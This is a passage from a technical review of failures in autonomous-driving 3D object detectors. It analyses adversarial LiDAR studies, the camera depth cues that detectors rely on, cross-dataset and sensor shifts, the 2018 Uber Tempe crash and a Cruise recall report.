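Some of the difference comes from how the first layers combine the values of individual points. If the points in one column give a feature the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, PointPillars keeps the largest, 0.4. When an attack adds a point with the value 1.6, the column's value becomes 1.6 and the original points no longer affect it. An average would rise only from 0.3 to 0.625.

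Cell size could help to explain the effect of the shifts. If points are spread evenly and all move five centimetres sideways, half of them enter a new cell when cells are 10 centimetres wide, but only a quarter do when cells are 20 centimetres wide. A point that moves straight up or down can also enter a new voxel, but it stays in the same pillar because pillars have no boundaries in height. A detector with small voxels could therefore receive a very different grid after a shift, which could change its output even if it has not stored a template.

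Even the ranking of the designs depends on the attack. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, also shifted points, and found voxel detectors sturdier than point-based ones. They traced part of this advantage to a weakness in the attack. Many voxel detectors begin with the average f of the n points in a voxel, so the gradient of the loss L with respect to any one of those points is

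$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

A gradient attack pushes every point in a voxel in the same direction, so it can't give each point its own best move. The researchers also found that PointPillars' pillar encoding made it more vulnerable to shifts, whereas in Chandorkar and colleagues' tests it withstood shifts best. Because the ranking changes with the attack, it is weak evidence about what each detector has learned.

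LiDAttack's failure also casts some doubt on the memorisation claim, since the attack changed AP for cars on nuScenes by no more than 0.3%. If detectors recognised only memorised shapes and densities, many departures from them should impair detection, including some that a search without gradients could find. LiDAttack's changes may have been too small to do so. Either way, the failure of one black-box attack doesn't justify Chandorkar and colleagues' broader statement that the detectors are robust to such attacks, because others may still succeed. Cao and colleagues' black-box search, for example, produced objects that Apollo often missed.

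Chandorkar and colleagues also compared attacks on the outer part of each object, where most edges and corners lie, with attacks on the inner part. Both were similarly successful for most of the five worst-affected combinations of detector and attack. If the detectors relied on a memorised outline, attacks on the outer part would presumably have been more successful.

The study doesn't measure memorisation directly. A researcher could do so by comparing a detector's scores on cars from its training scans with its scores on new cars of similar shape, distance and point count. Another test would check whether cars become easier to hide from the detector as their shapes differ more from those in the training data. Until someone runs such tests, "sensitive to point positions" describes the evidence better than "memorised templates".

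### Cars that could not be there

An older experiment relates to the part of the claim about density. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) wanted to know why a detector would report a car from about 60 false points when a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. A real car returns few points when something stands in front of it or when it is far away, and they suspected that detectors ignore both conditions.

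To test this, they took 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI scans and moved each car's points to between five and eight metres from the sensor, with nothing in front. A real car there would return many more points. PointPillars, PointRCNN and the detector in Baidu's Apollo 5.0 still found every one, and 99.5% of the scores changed by less than 10%. They repeated the test with 100 cars that were originally more than 30 metres away. The detectors again found all of them, and 99.5% of the scores changed by less than 7.5%.

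This is close to an ideal single-factor experiment, because the points on the car keep their arrangement and only their position and surroundings change. It shows that the three detectors did not check whether a car's point density made sense for its distance. If they had memorised what a nearby car normally looks like, the sparse cars should have scored lower. The detectors may still have learned several typical densities without connecting them to distance.

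The impossible cars are partly a side effect of the detectors' design. Sun and colleagues point out that Apollo's input features leave out location and that PointRCNN measures positions from the centre of each proposed box. Both choices help a detector recognise the same car wherever it stands, which is usually desirable.

Sun and colleagues also trained PointPillars and PointRCNN on scans containing false cars. The share of false cars accepted by the detectors fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, but detection of KITTI's hardest real cars got worse by more than 10%. The researchers conclude that such designs cannot learn occlusion correctly. However, the training set used only 100 different false cars, so a larger and more varied set might have worked better.

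### How current detectors compare

These three detectors are now old. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer systems on simulated attacks in Waymo scans. One kind of attack inserts the recorded points of a real car where there is no car. The other removes most or all points from a sector around a real vehicle. In the table, the inserted cars have 500 to 1,000 points and a fixed place on the road, and the removal deletes 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector. A box had to reach an IoU of 0.7 to count as a detection.

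| Detector | Scans used | mAP on ordinary scans | Inserted cars accepted | Real vehicles missed after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

*ATLAS* concludes that detectors that do better on ordinary scans cope better with removed points but accept inserted cars more often. The number of scans a detector uses seems to matter more than its overall accuracy. DSVT, which uses a single scan, is nearly as accurate as MSF but behaves much more like the basic CenterPoint. Giving CenterPoint four scans instead of one raised its mAP by only 3.4 points, but the share of vehicles it missed after removal fell by 18 percentage points and the share of inserted cars it accepted rose by 13 percentage points.

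Earlier scans can help a detector when points are removed, because they may still contain the missing vehicle. With a 40-degree sector, the four-scan CenterPoint missed about 47% of vehicles when only the latest scan had lost its points, and about 90% when all four had. Its advantage therefore comes largely from having more input. In the 20-degree test, which deleted every point in the sector, all nine detectors missed at least 94% of the vehicles. This test doesn't measure how well they recognise a vehicle, because almost none of the vehicles' points remained.

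The results for inserted cars are harder to interpret. The cars come from real recordings, and the simulation makes them block the points behind them, so a good detector should find many of them. A weaker detector may miss an inserted car because it also misses real cars of that kind, rather than because it responds to something artificial in the scene. *ATLAS* would need each detector's recall on real cars with similar points at the same distance to distinguish these explanations.

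*ATLAS* suggests that a common training method, ground-truth sampling, may teach detectors to accept cars that could not be there. The method copies labelled cars from one scan and pastes them into another, which can violate the rules of occlusion. This explanation would also fit Sun and colleagues' finding that PointPillars and PointRCNN accepted more false cars as their ordinary accuracy improved during training.

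The evidence for this is indirect. *ATLAS* added a memory of occupied space to one detector, PHiM, which then missed fewer vehicles after removal but accepted more inserted cars in five of six tests. *ATLAS* inferred that training with pasted cars was probably responsible. But the memory also raised PHiM's mAP on ordinary scans from 49.0 to 54.3, so PHiM may simply have become better at finding all cars, real or inserted. The experiment did not vary the pasting. Training PHiM with and without pasted cars would test the explanation directly.

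## Camera-based detectors and the cues they use for distance

A LiDAR measures the distance to every point it returns, so the detectors in the last section did not have to estimate it. A camera-based detector must estimate it, and can recognise a car but still put it in the wrong place. The direction of this error and its size in metres may reveal how the detector judges distance.

### Two formulas for distance

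A single image does not determine distance. If everything on a street were twice as large and twice as far away, and the camera were twice as high, the picture would look the same. A detector therefore needs outside knowledge, such as the usual size of a car or the height of the camera.

Suppose a camera at height C looks straight ahead over flat ground. A point at distance Z and d metres below the camera appears fd/Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a car of height H, the wheels touch the ground at fC/Z pixels below the horizon and the roof is at f(C − H)/Z. The car's height in the image, h, is the difference between the two, fH/Z. If y is the contact point's distance below the horizon, there are two ways to calculate Z:

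$$Z = \frac{fH}{h} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Z = \frac{fC}{y}$$

The first formula requires the car's real height, and the second requires the camera's height.

With f = 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres high and 30 metres away appears 50 pixels tall and touches the ground 50 pixels below the horizon. Both formulas give 30 metres. If someone raises the camera to 2.25 metres, the car still appears about 50 pixels tall, but its contact point is now 75 pixels below the horizon. The size formula still gives 30 metres, while the ground formula gives 20 metres if it uses the old camera height.

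The length of a real car complicates the size formula. As Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, a car's height in the image depends on its nearest part, so the formula gives the distance to the nearest corner rather than the centre. They add a correction for a car of length L and width W:

$$\Delta = \frac{L}{2}|\sin\gamma| + \frac{W}{2}|\cos\gamma|$$

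where γ is the angle between the car's length and the image plane. For a four-metre car seen from behind, the correction is two metres. Without it, the error grows with the size of the vehicle, even if every input is exact. A detector that places trucks too close may therefore have a faulty formula, not a poor representation of trucks.

### Cars pasted into other photographs

Van Dijk and de Croon tested which of the two cues, an object's size or its position in the image, four depth networks used in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (2019). Depth networks estimate a distance for every pixel but don't detect objects. The researchers cut cars out of KITTI photographs and pasted them into free spaces in others, imitating distances up to three times the original. They changed both the car's size and its position in one set of images, only its position in another, and only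 its size in a third.

The networks' distance estimates still roughly followed the intended distance when only the vertical position changed, but none of the four networks' estimates changed when only the size did. The networks had different designs and training methods, so the reliance on vertical position was not specific to one of them.

The networks may not have been making a mistake. The shrunken car's wheels stayed at the same place on the road, so it looked just like a miniature car at the original distance. The networks' answer is correct if the ground is a better guide to distance than the usual size of cars.

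The networks also corrected only partly for camera tilt, which the researchers simulated by cropping the photographs at different heights. In the study's preprint, one network, MonoDepth, corrected for about 71% of the shift. Tilting the camera in the example above up by one degree moves the scene about 17 pixels down the image. A network that corrected for 71% of this shift would place the car at about 27 metres instead of 30.

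Detectors might behave differently because their training labels include each object's real size. None of the four depth networks learned from such labels.

### Detectors at an unfamiliar camera height

In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested two single-camera detectors, GUP Net and DEVIANT, at camera heights absent from the training data. They trained both on CARLA simulator images taken at the height of a passenger car's camera, then lowered the camera to the height of a small robot or raised it to that of a truck. The table gives GUP Net's results, with AP for cars at an IoU of 0.7. A positive error means the detector placed cars too far away.

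| Source of distance | AP, 0.70 m lower | AP, training height | AP, 0.76 m higher | Mean error, lower | Mean error, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (standard GUP Net) | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 | +0.53 m | −0.63 m |
| Ground formula only | 1.0 | 26.6 | 5.4 | −0.80 m | +0.55 m |
| Average of both (CHARM3R) | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 | +0.07 m | −0.02 m |
| Standard GUP Net trained at the test height | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 | +0.03 m | +0.03 m |

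Distance was the largest source of error. When Kumar and colleagues replaced GUP Net's predicted distances with the true ones, AP at the greater height rose from 7.2 to 39.0. Correcting the sideways position instead raised it only to 12.7.

The regressed and ground-based distances err in opposite directions, and Kumar and colleagues offer a proof for each trend. For regression, they assume that the estimated distance decreases linearly, with slope β, as the car's centre moves down the image. Raising the camera by ΔH moves the centre down by fΔH/Z pixels, so the estimate decreases by βfΔH/Z. This result depends on the linear assumption, which may not hold for a real network.

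The proof for the ground formula has a gap. With the new camera height, the estimate is

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{f(C + \Delta H)}{y + f\Delta H/Z}$$

where y is the contact point's old position. The proof drops the second term in the denominator because ΔH is small compared with Z. But y equals fC/Z, so it shrinks with distance in the same way, and the dropped term is half as large as y when a 1.5-metre camera rises by 0.75 metres. In the earlier example, the shortened formula gives 2,250/50 = 45 metres. The full one gives 2,250/75 = 30 metres, which is correct.

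The ground formula therefore produces no trend if it uses the new camera height and the right contact point. The most likely cause of the measured trend is that the network misplaces the contact point. If the contact points in its training data were nearer the horizon, it might put this one at 73 pixels instead of 75. The estimated distance would then be 30.8 metres, an error in the same direction as the observed one and about the same size.

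Averaging the two estimates almost cancels their mean errors and raises AP from 7.2 to 27.3 at the greater height. This is still far below the 62.3 of a detector trained at that height, partly because individual estimates can be far too large or too small even when the mean error is near zero. The weights also have to be fixed in advance. When the network learned them, AP at the greater height was only 9.5, probably because relying on the ground formula did not improve its predictions on the training images.

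The gain on real data was tiny. Kumar and colleagues trained GUP Net on nuScenes, where the camera is mounted 1.51 metres above the ground, and tested it on CODa, a dataset from a campus robot whose camera is at 0.75 metres. AP for cars at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 0.02 to 0.30, compared with 28.6 for a detector trained on CODa. The two datasets differ in much more than camera height.

### Reading the size of an error

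GUP Net's AP falls from 53.8 to 7.2 with the new view, but the drop doesn't show why. The errors in metres are more informative because the two formulas predict different errors.

If the original camera was about 1.5 metres above the ground, as on the nuScenes car that the simulation imitates, a detector that relied only on the contact point and the old camera height would underestimate every distance by about a third after the camera was raised. For a car 20 metres away, the error would be 6.7 metres, whereas GUP Net's mean underestimate was 0.63 metres. With the lower camera, the hypothetical detector would overestimate the distance to the same car by 17.5 metres, whereas GUP Net's mean overestimate was 0.53 metres.

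GUP Net evidently depends much less on the contact point than the older depth networks seemed to. If its estimate were a weighted average of the two formulas, and a typical car were 20 metres away, the ground formula would get less than a tenth of the weight. This fits the detector's design, since Zhang and colleagues list GUP Net and DEVIANT among the detectors that build on the size formula. AP still falls steeply because a four-metre car's box fails the strict IoU test if it is shifted 0.75 metres along its length.

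Part of the small remaining error comes from the car's apparent height rather than its contact point. A camera above roof height also sees the top of the car, whose far edge appears higher in the image than the near edge. For a box-shaped car four metres long, seen from behind at 30 metres, raising the camera from 1.5 to 2.25 metres increases the car's height in the image from 53.6 to 56.9 pixels. The size formula, with the two-metre correction, then gives 28.4 metres, so even a detector that ignored the contact point would underestimate the distance.

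Lowering the camera doesn't change the car's height in the image in this way, so the overestimate at the lower camera height is better evidence that vertical position has some influence on GUP Net.

### Detectors with several cameras

Many newer detectors combine several cameras into one bird's-eye-view map. They receive each camera's calibration, meaning its position, direction and focal length. For each cell of the map, BEVFormer calculates where points above that cell would appear in the images and collects the features there. This builds the ground formula, with the correct camera height, into the detector. BEVDet instead estimates distances for the image features and then places them on the map.

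Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, simulated the same scenes with the cameras of an SUV and of a small car. The small car's cameras were closer together and 50 centimetres lower. Detectors that build their map the way BEVFormer does were the most robust to the change. Their built-in geometry may be the reason, but the detectors differ in other ways too.

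Changing the lens causes a different problem. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) rendered the same scenes with 14 camera arrangements. Three of their four detectors almost stopped working when the field of view changed. One arrangement widened the view from 65 to 90 degrees, which reduces f from about 1,000 pixels to 640. Because f appears in both formulas, a detector that still used the old value would place everything about 1.6 times too far away with either cue. The detectors were weak even with the cameras they were trained on, where the best averaged an mAP of 0.16.

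In *CoIn3D*, Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) also got their largest gain by correcting for focal length. They trained a detector called BEVDepth on nuScenes and tested it on Waymo, where its mAP was 0.04, compared with 0.55 after training on Waymo itself. Adding training images rendered from many camera positions did not help by itself. When they also scaled the features according to focal length, mAP rose to 0.33. They then added a map of how far away each pixel would be if it showed the ground, which raised mAP only to 0.37. But they added the ground map second, and it also depends on focal length, so the experiment doesn't measure the two cues separately.

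A detector can fail in a similar way when no distance cue has changed. In *NCGR*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave BEVFormer unchanged images but wrong calibration for five cameras. Its nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in the boxes, was 28.0%. Adding a module that learned to shift where BEVFormer collects image features raised the score to 39.7%. Much of the damage evidently came from collecting features from the wrong part of the image.

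All these tests change the cameras. Tests that make controlled changes to an object's position or background are harder to find for multi-camera detectors. *ContextShift* (2026) replaces the backgrounds of objects in ordinary photographs, but it tests 2D detectors, which don't estimate distance. *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection* (2025) inserts 3D models into reconstructed driving scenes to create training images. The same technique could produce a proper conflict test, for example by moving a car farther away and enlarging it so that its size in the image stays the same.

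### Where cue conflicts mislead

Editing an image can change more than the intended cue. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto a road, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in their place. Both objects appeared in the map when a dark shadow was added underneath, so the network's response depended on a detail unrelated to size or position. Rendering the whole scene avoids pasted edges and missing shadows, though simulation artefacts can still affect the result.

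Research on image classification has run into the same difficulty with pictures such as the cat with elephant-skin texture, which are supposed to set shape against texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the texture in these pictures also carries colour and pieces of outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples of such leakage, and describes the usual measure of shape bias:

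$$\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. If a network chose the shape's class for 10 pictures, the texture's class for 5 and something else for 85, its shape bias would be 67%, even though most of its answers matched neither cue. Sorting a detector's distance estimates into "size" and "ground" could mislead in the same way, because shrinking a car also removes detail and moving it up the image also changes what surrounds it.

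*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that a conflict between two cues shows which one dominates, but not how much a network needs each one in ordinary images. The network's features may still contain the losing cue.

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, found that models that answer questions about images can encode which of two objects is closer and still answer incorrectly. In rendered scenes where the farther object sat lower in the picture, one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, picked the closer object only 42.8% of the time, but a linear classifier recovered the correct order from the model's internal features in 99.0% of cases. They trained the classifier on scenes in which neither size nor vertical position predicted the answer, so it could not simply have learned those cues.

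Strengthening the depth signal inside the model, without supplying the right answer, then raised accuracy to 71.4%. The model had encoded the information but gave it too little weight. In another model, Gemma-4-12B, the same intervention raised accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%, so a model can't always easily use information that a classifier can read. These models are not 3D detectors, but they show why a detector that follows the wrong cue may still encode the right distance.

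## Failures on ordinary data and in cars on the road

Detectors also fail on scans that nobody has altered, often because they were trained on scans from another country. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained PointRCNN on KITTI's German scans and tested it on Waymo's American ones. Its 3D AP was 11.9 for the easiest cars, those in full view within 30 metres. The same detector trained on Waymo data scored 85.3.

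PointRCNN found most of the American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size, which is why it scored only 11.9.

### Boxes the size of German cars

The average car is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high in KITTI's labels, and 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 metres in Waymo's. If a detector draws a box of the average KITTI size inside an average Waymo car, the box fills only 53% of the car's volume, so the IoU is 0.53. The car counts as missed at the usual threshold of 0.7, although a planner would still receive a box where the car is.

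Wang and colleagues checked for this by lowering the threshold. They tested PointRCNN detectors on KITTI after training them on KITTI, Waymo, nuScenes and two other American datasets, Argoverse and Lyft. The detector trained on KITTI was far ahead at a threshold of 0.7, but the others did about as well below about 0.4.

They then took every predicted box that overlapped a real car by more than 0.2 and gave it that car's true size, without moving or turning it. The table compares the result with some more practical corrections. It gives AP for the easiest cars, both in 3D and from above, where height doesn't count.

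| PointRCNN | KITTI to Waymo, from above | KITTI to Waymo, 3D | Waymo to KITTI, from above | Waymo to KITTI, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 45.2 | 11.9 | 51.9 | 13.1 |
| Mean size difference added to every box | 86.1 | 16.2 | 64.0 | 3.9 |
| Fine-tuned on resized cars | 84.6 | 53.3 | 82.1 | 48.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 labelled scenes from the new dataset | 87.4 | 70.9 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| True size given to each detected car | – | 77.1 | – | 78.2 |
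| Trained on the new dataset | 90.1 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 82.5 |

With the true sizes, AP on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1, closing almost 90% of the gap to the detector trained on Waymo. This figure is slightly too high, because the true sizes would presumably also help that detector.

The true size of each car isn't available in real use, so Wang and colleagues tried a correction that needs only the mean size of cars in the new place. They calculated how much longer, wider and taller the average Waymo car is than the average KITTI car, enlarged every labelled car in the KITTI training scenes by that amount, and stretched the points inside to fit. Fine-tuning on these scenes raised AP by 41.4 points, to 53.3.

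Wang and colleagues also tried adding the mean difference to each predicted box, without any further training. Seen from above, this closed most of the gap (86.1 against 90.1), so the network already located the cars well enough on the ground. In 3D it barely helped, and in the other direction it made the score worse. The remaining error must be vertical, since the two measures differ only in the vertical dimension. Wang and colleagues suspect that they over-corrected, because the predicted sizes had already moved slightly towards the real ones. For example, if a detector had correctly predicted a height of 1.79 metres, adding the mean difference of 0.26 metres would reduce the IoU to 0.87 before any other error counted.

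### Why the detector has to guess

A LiDAR measures only the near side of a car, so a detector has to estimate the rest from the cars it was trained on. A scan taken from directly behind a car misses the bonnet and may contain nothing that determines the car's length. Wang and colleagues think this is why size matters so much. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup more than five metres long, while Germany's was the four-metre Volkswagen Golf.

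The hidden side can't be the full explanation, though. A box 3.89 metres long on a 4.80-metre car still has an IoU of 0.81 if its width and height are right. For the average car, at least two dimensions must be wrong to bring the IoU below 0.7, and a LiDAR behind the car can usually measure both width and height. When PointRCNN was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, its boxes stayed close to the car sizes in Waymo, so it seems to have relied on its training data even when the scan contained better evidence.

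Some of the size difference may come from how the cars were labelled. Wang and colleagues compared the datasets with car sales. The average car sold in the United States was 75 centimetres longer and 14 centimetres wider than the average car sold in Germany. Cars in the other datasets were 78 centimetres longer and 37 centimetres wider than those in KITTI. Sales therefore account for nearly all the extra length but less than half the extra width. KITTI's cars are older, and Waymo puts trucks in the same class as cars, which could explain some of the rest. The other datasets' annotators may also have drawn looser boxes. A detector could not learn another team's labelling habits from KITTI, however well it recognised cars.

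*MDT3D* (2023) objects that the size correction requires size statistics from labeled data in the new location, which engineers rarely have. Wang and colleagues had tried the sales figures instead and found they worked only slightly less well.

### Other differences between the datasets

These datasets also differ in ways that are easier for a network to detect than car size. Waymo's scans have about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes scans. Wang and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the five datasets a car came from, using only the points on that car, and it was almost always right. A classifier that used only the car's length, width and height could reliably separate KITTI from the other four.

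The pattern of points therefore identifies a dataset better than size does, but correcting size alone recovered more than half of the lost AP. A difference that one network detects easily may not be the one that makes another network fail.

Point density affects how well some detectors work on new datasets. PointRCNN resamples each scan to a fixed number of points, which removes some of the difference in density between datasets. PIXOR doesn't resample, and it often lost more accuracy than PointRCNN on a new dataset. When Wang and colleagues resampled PIXOR's input in the same way, the version trained on Waymo became more accurate on other datasets.

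### Changing the anchor after training

*An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the size explanation without retraining. SECOND predicts a box's dimensions as multiples of the dimensions of a template box, called an anchor. If the network outputs a multiple of 1 for length, replacing a 4.8-metre anchor with a 3.9-metre one shortens the predicted car from 4.8 to 3.9 metres, even though the output is the same.

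Eskandar and colleagues trained detectors on cars in one dataset and then tried different anchors on another. The table gives 3D AP before and after they chose the best anchor.

| Detector | Waymo to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes | nuScenes to KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 16.4 → 66.8 | 18.7 → 21.3 | 5.0 → 41.6 |
| PointPillars | 10.5 → 65.1 | 21.0 → 23.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| PV-RCNN | 9.7 → 40.9 | 20.1 → 22.3 | 14.8 → 26.7 |
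| PointRCNN | 5.4 → 35.6 | 1.3 → 14.3 | 15.0 → 27.1 |

Changing the anchor in SECOND or PointPillars does not change the features or detection scores. It changes only the boxes and, as a result, which of them the final step deletes as duplicates. SECOND's gain of 50 points on KITTI must therefore come from the geometry of its boxes, and the features it learned from American cars were good enough to detect German ones.

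This is close to the test of freezing the features and refitting the read-out, except that the researchers refitted only the anchor's dimensions. They chose those dimensions using labels from the test data. That would be a serious flaw in a proposed method, but it matters less here because so few numbers can hardly encode thousands of cars. The evidence is less clear for PV-RCNN and PointRCNN, because their second stage collects features from inside the proposed boxes, so a new anchor changes that stage's input too.

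Anchors alone don't explain the size error. CenterPoint has no anchors, yet it scored only 13.9 when Eskandar and colleagues trained it on Waymo and tested it on KITTI. It must have learned the typical sizes from the labels.

The best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even when the cars in the new dataset were larger on average. If changing the anchor only corrected for mean car size, the best anchor for larger cars should have been larger. The new anchor may also correct some other error in the boxes, such as their vertical position.

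Eskandar and colleagues conclude that detectors have learned "a generalizable representation, albeit at different scales". The results for SECOND and PointPillars support this well for the move from Waymo to KITTI, but the results for the move from Waymo to nuScenes don't, since the best anchor added less than three points for most detectors. Cars in Waymo and nuScenes are similar in size, but the sensors are very different.

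### When the sensor changes

The nuScenes scanner's 32 beams cover a wider vertical angle than Waymo's. PV-RCNN scored 20.4 on nuScenes cars when trained on Waymo and 37.9 when trained on nuScenes.

*Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022) separates two effects that such comparisons often mix. One is how much a trained detector loses when it receives scans from a different sensor, and the other is how much worse a detector is because its training scans came from a different sensor. In the studies by Wang and Eskandar, the sensor used in testing seems to matter more. PointRCNN trained on nuScenes scored 40.7 in bird's-eye view on moderately difficult nuScenes cars but 68.2 on Waymo's, which have far more points. When Eskandar and colleagues thinned KITTI's scans from 64 beams to 16, all nine detectors trained on the thinned scans did better on the full scans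 than on the thinned ones.

Sparse scans evidently contain enough information to find many more cars than a detector trained on full scans finds in them. In another test by Eskandar and colleagues, PV-RCNN trained on full scans scored 54.1 for cars in scans with 16 beams. When they randomly removed beams during training, it scored 71.6, almost as high as a version trained only on 16-beam scans (72.7). The detector trained on full scans had not learned to use the information available in sparse ones. Its features or its read-out could be at fault.

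Voxel size also contributes. With fewer beams, more of the short voxels on a car are empty and give the network no input. Making the voxels taller raised mAP on 16-beam scans by three to seven points and had little effect on the full scans.

Eskandar and colleagues, by contrast, infer from tests in rain that bad weather makes detection inherently hard, and that unfamiliarity isn't the main problem. On scans from Kirkland, a mostly rainy part of the Waymo data, detectors trained on clear-weather scans did as well as or better than detectors trained on Kirkland itself, especially for pedestrians. But the Kirkland training set has about 21,000 labelled pedestrians, roughly a twentieth of the number in the clear-weather set. The extra examples may have outweighed the disadvantage of training in the wrong weather.

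*Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) adds 3D labels to more than 51,000 scans from sensors on a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. The car's roll and pitch stay below five degrees, while those of the drone and the robot reach 20. The robot also scans most objects from below, and the drone scans them from above.

Car size can't explain these differences, because a parked car is the same size whichever machine scans it. Methods designed to correct for viewpoint raised mAP by about 12 points for both the drone and the robot. They combine several changes, including shifting the points to the height of a car's sensor and aligning the network's features, so the total gain doesn't isolate the loss caused by geometry. Still, the gain shows that car size is the main obstacle only when the viewpoint stays roughly the same.

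### Rare objects and hard objects

Errors on ordinary data also vary within a dataset. Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects, which have too few training examples, from hard ones, for which the scan contains too little information. They tested whether this distinction predicts which errors more training data can fix.

To measure rareness, they took the bird's-eye-view features inside each vehicle's box and trained a second model to estimate how common such features are. If p(x) is the estimated density of training examples around the features x, an object's rareness is

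$$r = -\log p(x)$$

so an object with a tenth of the density scores 2.3 higher. Recall fell steadily as rareness increased.

Jiang and colleagues then started with a detector trained on 10% of the Waymo data and added human labels for 1,268 more vehicles, chosen in different ways. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5 for vehicles longer than seven metres, which they used as an example of a rare group.

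| How they chose the extra vehicles | AP for large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.355 |
| Largest known errors | 0.341 |
| Rarest features | 0.483 |

Choosing the vehicles on which the detector did worst was no better than choosing at random. Many of these vehicles were distant or mostly hidden, and more examples of that kind didn't help. A detector's worst failures are a poor guide to what it still needs to learn, unless the failures caused by poor input are removed first.

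Whether an object is rare or hard for a detector depends on the training data. Jiang and colleagues treat vehicles with few points as hard, but PV-RCNN improved greatly on sparse scans after training on some. A car with few points may therefore be both rare and hard for a detector trained only on dense scans.

Unlike most evidence about 3D detectors' failures, the rareness score is computed from the detector's features. If a flatbed trailer's features were like those of an ordinary car, the trailer would get a low score. The detector often misses these unusual vehicles, but its features evidently distinguish them from common ones. However, the method keeps the largest value of each feature inside the box, and a longer box covers more of the feature map, so some of the trucks' high rareness may come from the size of their boxes.

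Box size may also affect the AP for large vehicles. If only the back of an 11-metre truck is visible and the detector predicts a box five metres long, the IoU is at most 0.45, and the truck counts as missed.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the driving system's records that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while the vehicle was travelling at 44 miles per hour, and had tracked her until the crash.

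| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
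| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

The changing labels did so much harm because the system was designed to discard an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's class. It then predicted the path from the new class alone, and it treated any object of class "other" as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system discarded the record of her movement each time it changed her label.

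Uber's car had enough time to stop for the woman. Its system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, stopping from 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) takes about 42 metres, a distance the car covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The system classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, and if it had predicted her path then, it could have avoided her by ordinary braking. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed braking for one second under a rule that Uber had introduced because of false alarms.

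The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the safety driver was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests.

The unstable classes might suggest that the detector had learned "pedestrian" and "bicycle" as separate shapes and had trouble with a person pushing a bicycle. This would fit the results for pedestrians carrying objects in *OBJVanish*. But the NTSB gives another reason the system never classified her as a pedestrian: she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system's design did not allow for jaywalkers. If the system used the map when it assigned classes, her sensor data could have matched a pedestrian's exactly and she could still have received another label. The NTSB doesn't describe the network's features, so its report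 doesn't show whether the detector had learned the two classes as separate shapes.

Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). The new version keeps an object's history when its class changes, but Uber also changed other parts of the system, so the improvement doesn't show which part caused the wrong labels.

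### What companies report in recalls

When a company recalls a driving system in the United States, it files a short report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. These reports describe real failures, but the companies write them and usually leave the field for the cause empty. The systems also combine LiDAR with cameras and radar, so if one sensor misses an object and another finds it, there may be no collision and no report.

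Several of the failures involved objects that the system had recognised. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise describes a collision with an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its car had perceived both sections as the bus pulled out. When the rear section then hid the front one, the software predicted that the front would keep moving forward and pull the rear along. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. Cruise blamed the software's prediction of the bus's movement. The bus had an unusual shape, but nothing in this account suggests that the detector represented it badly.

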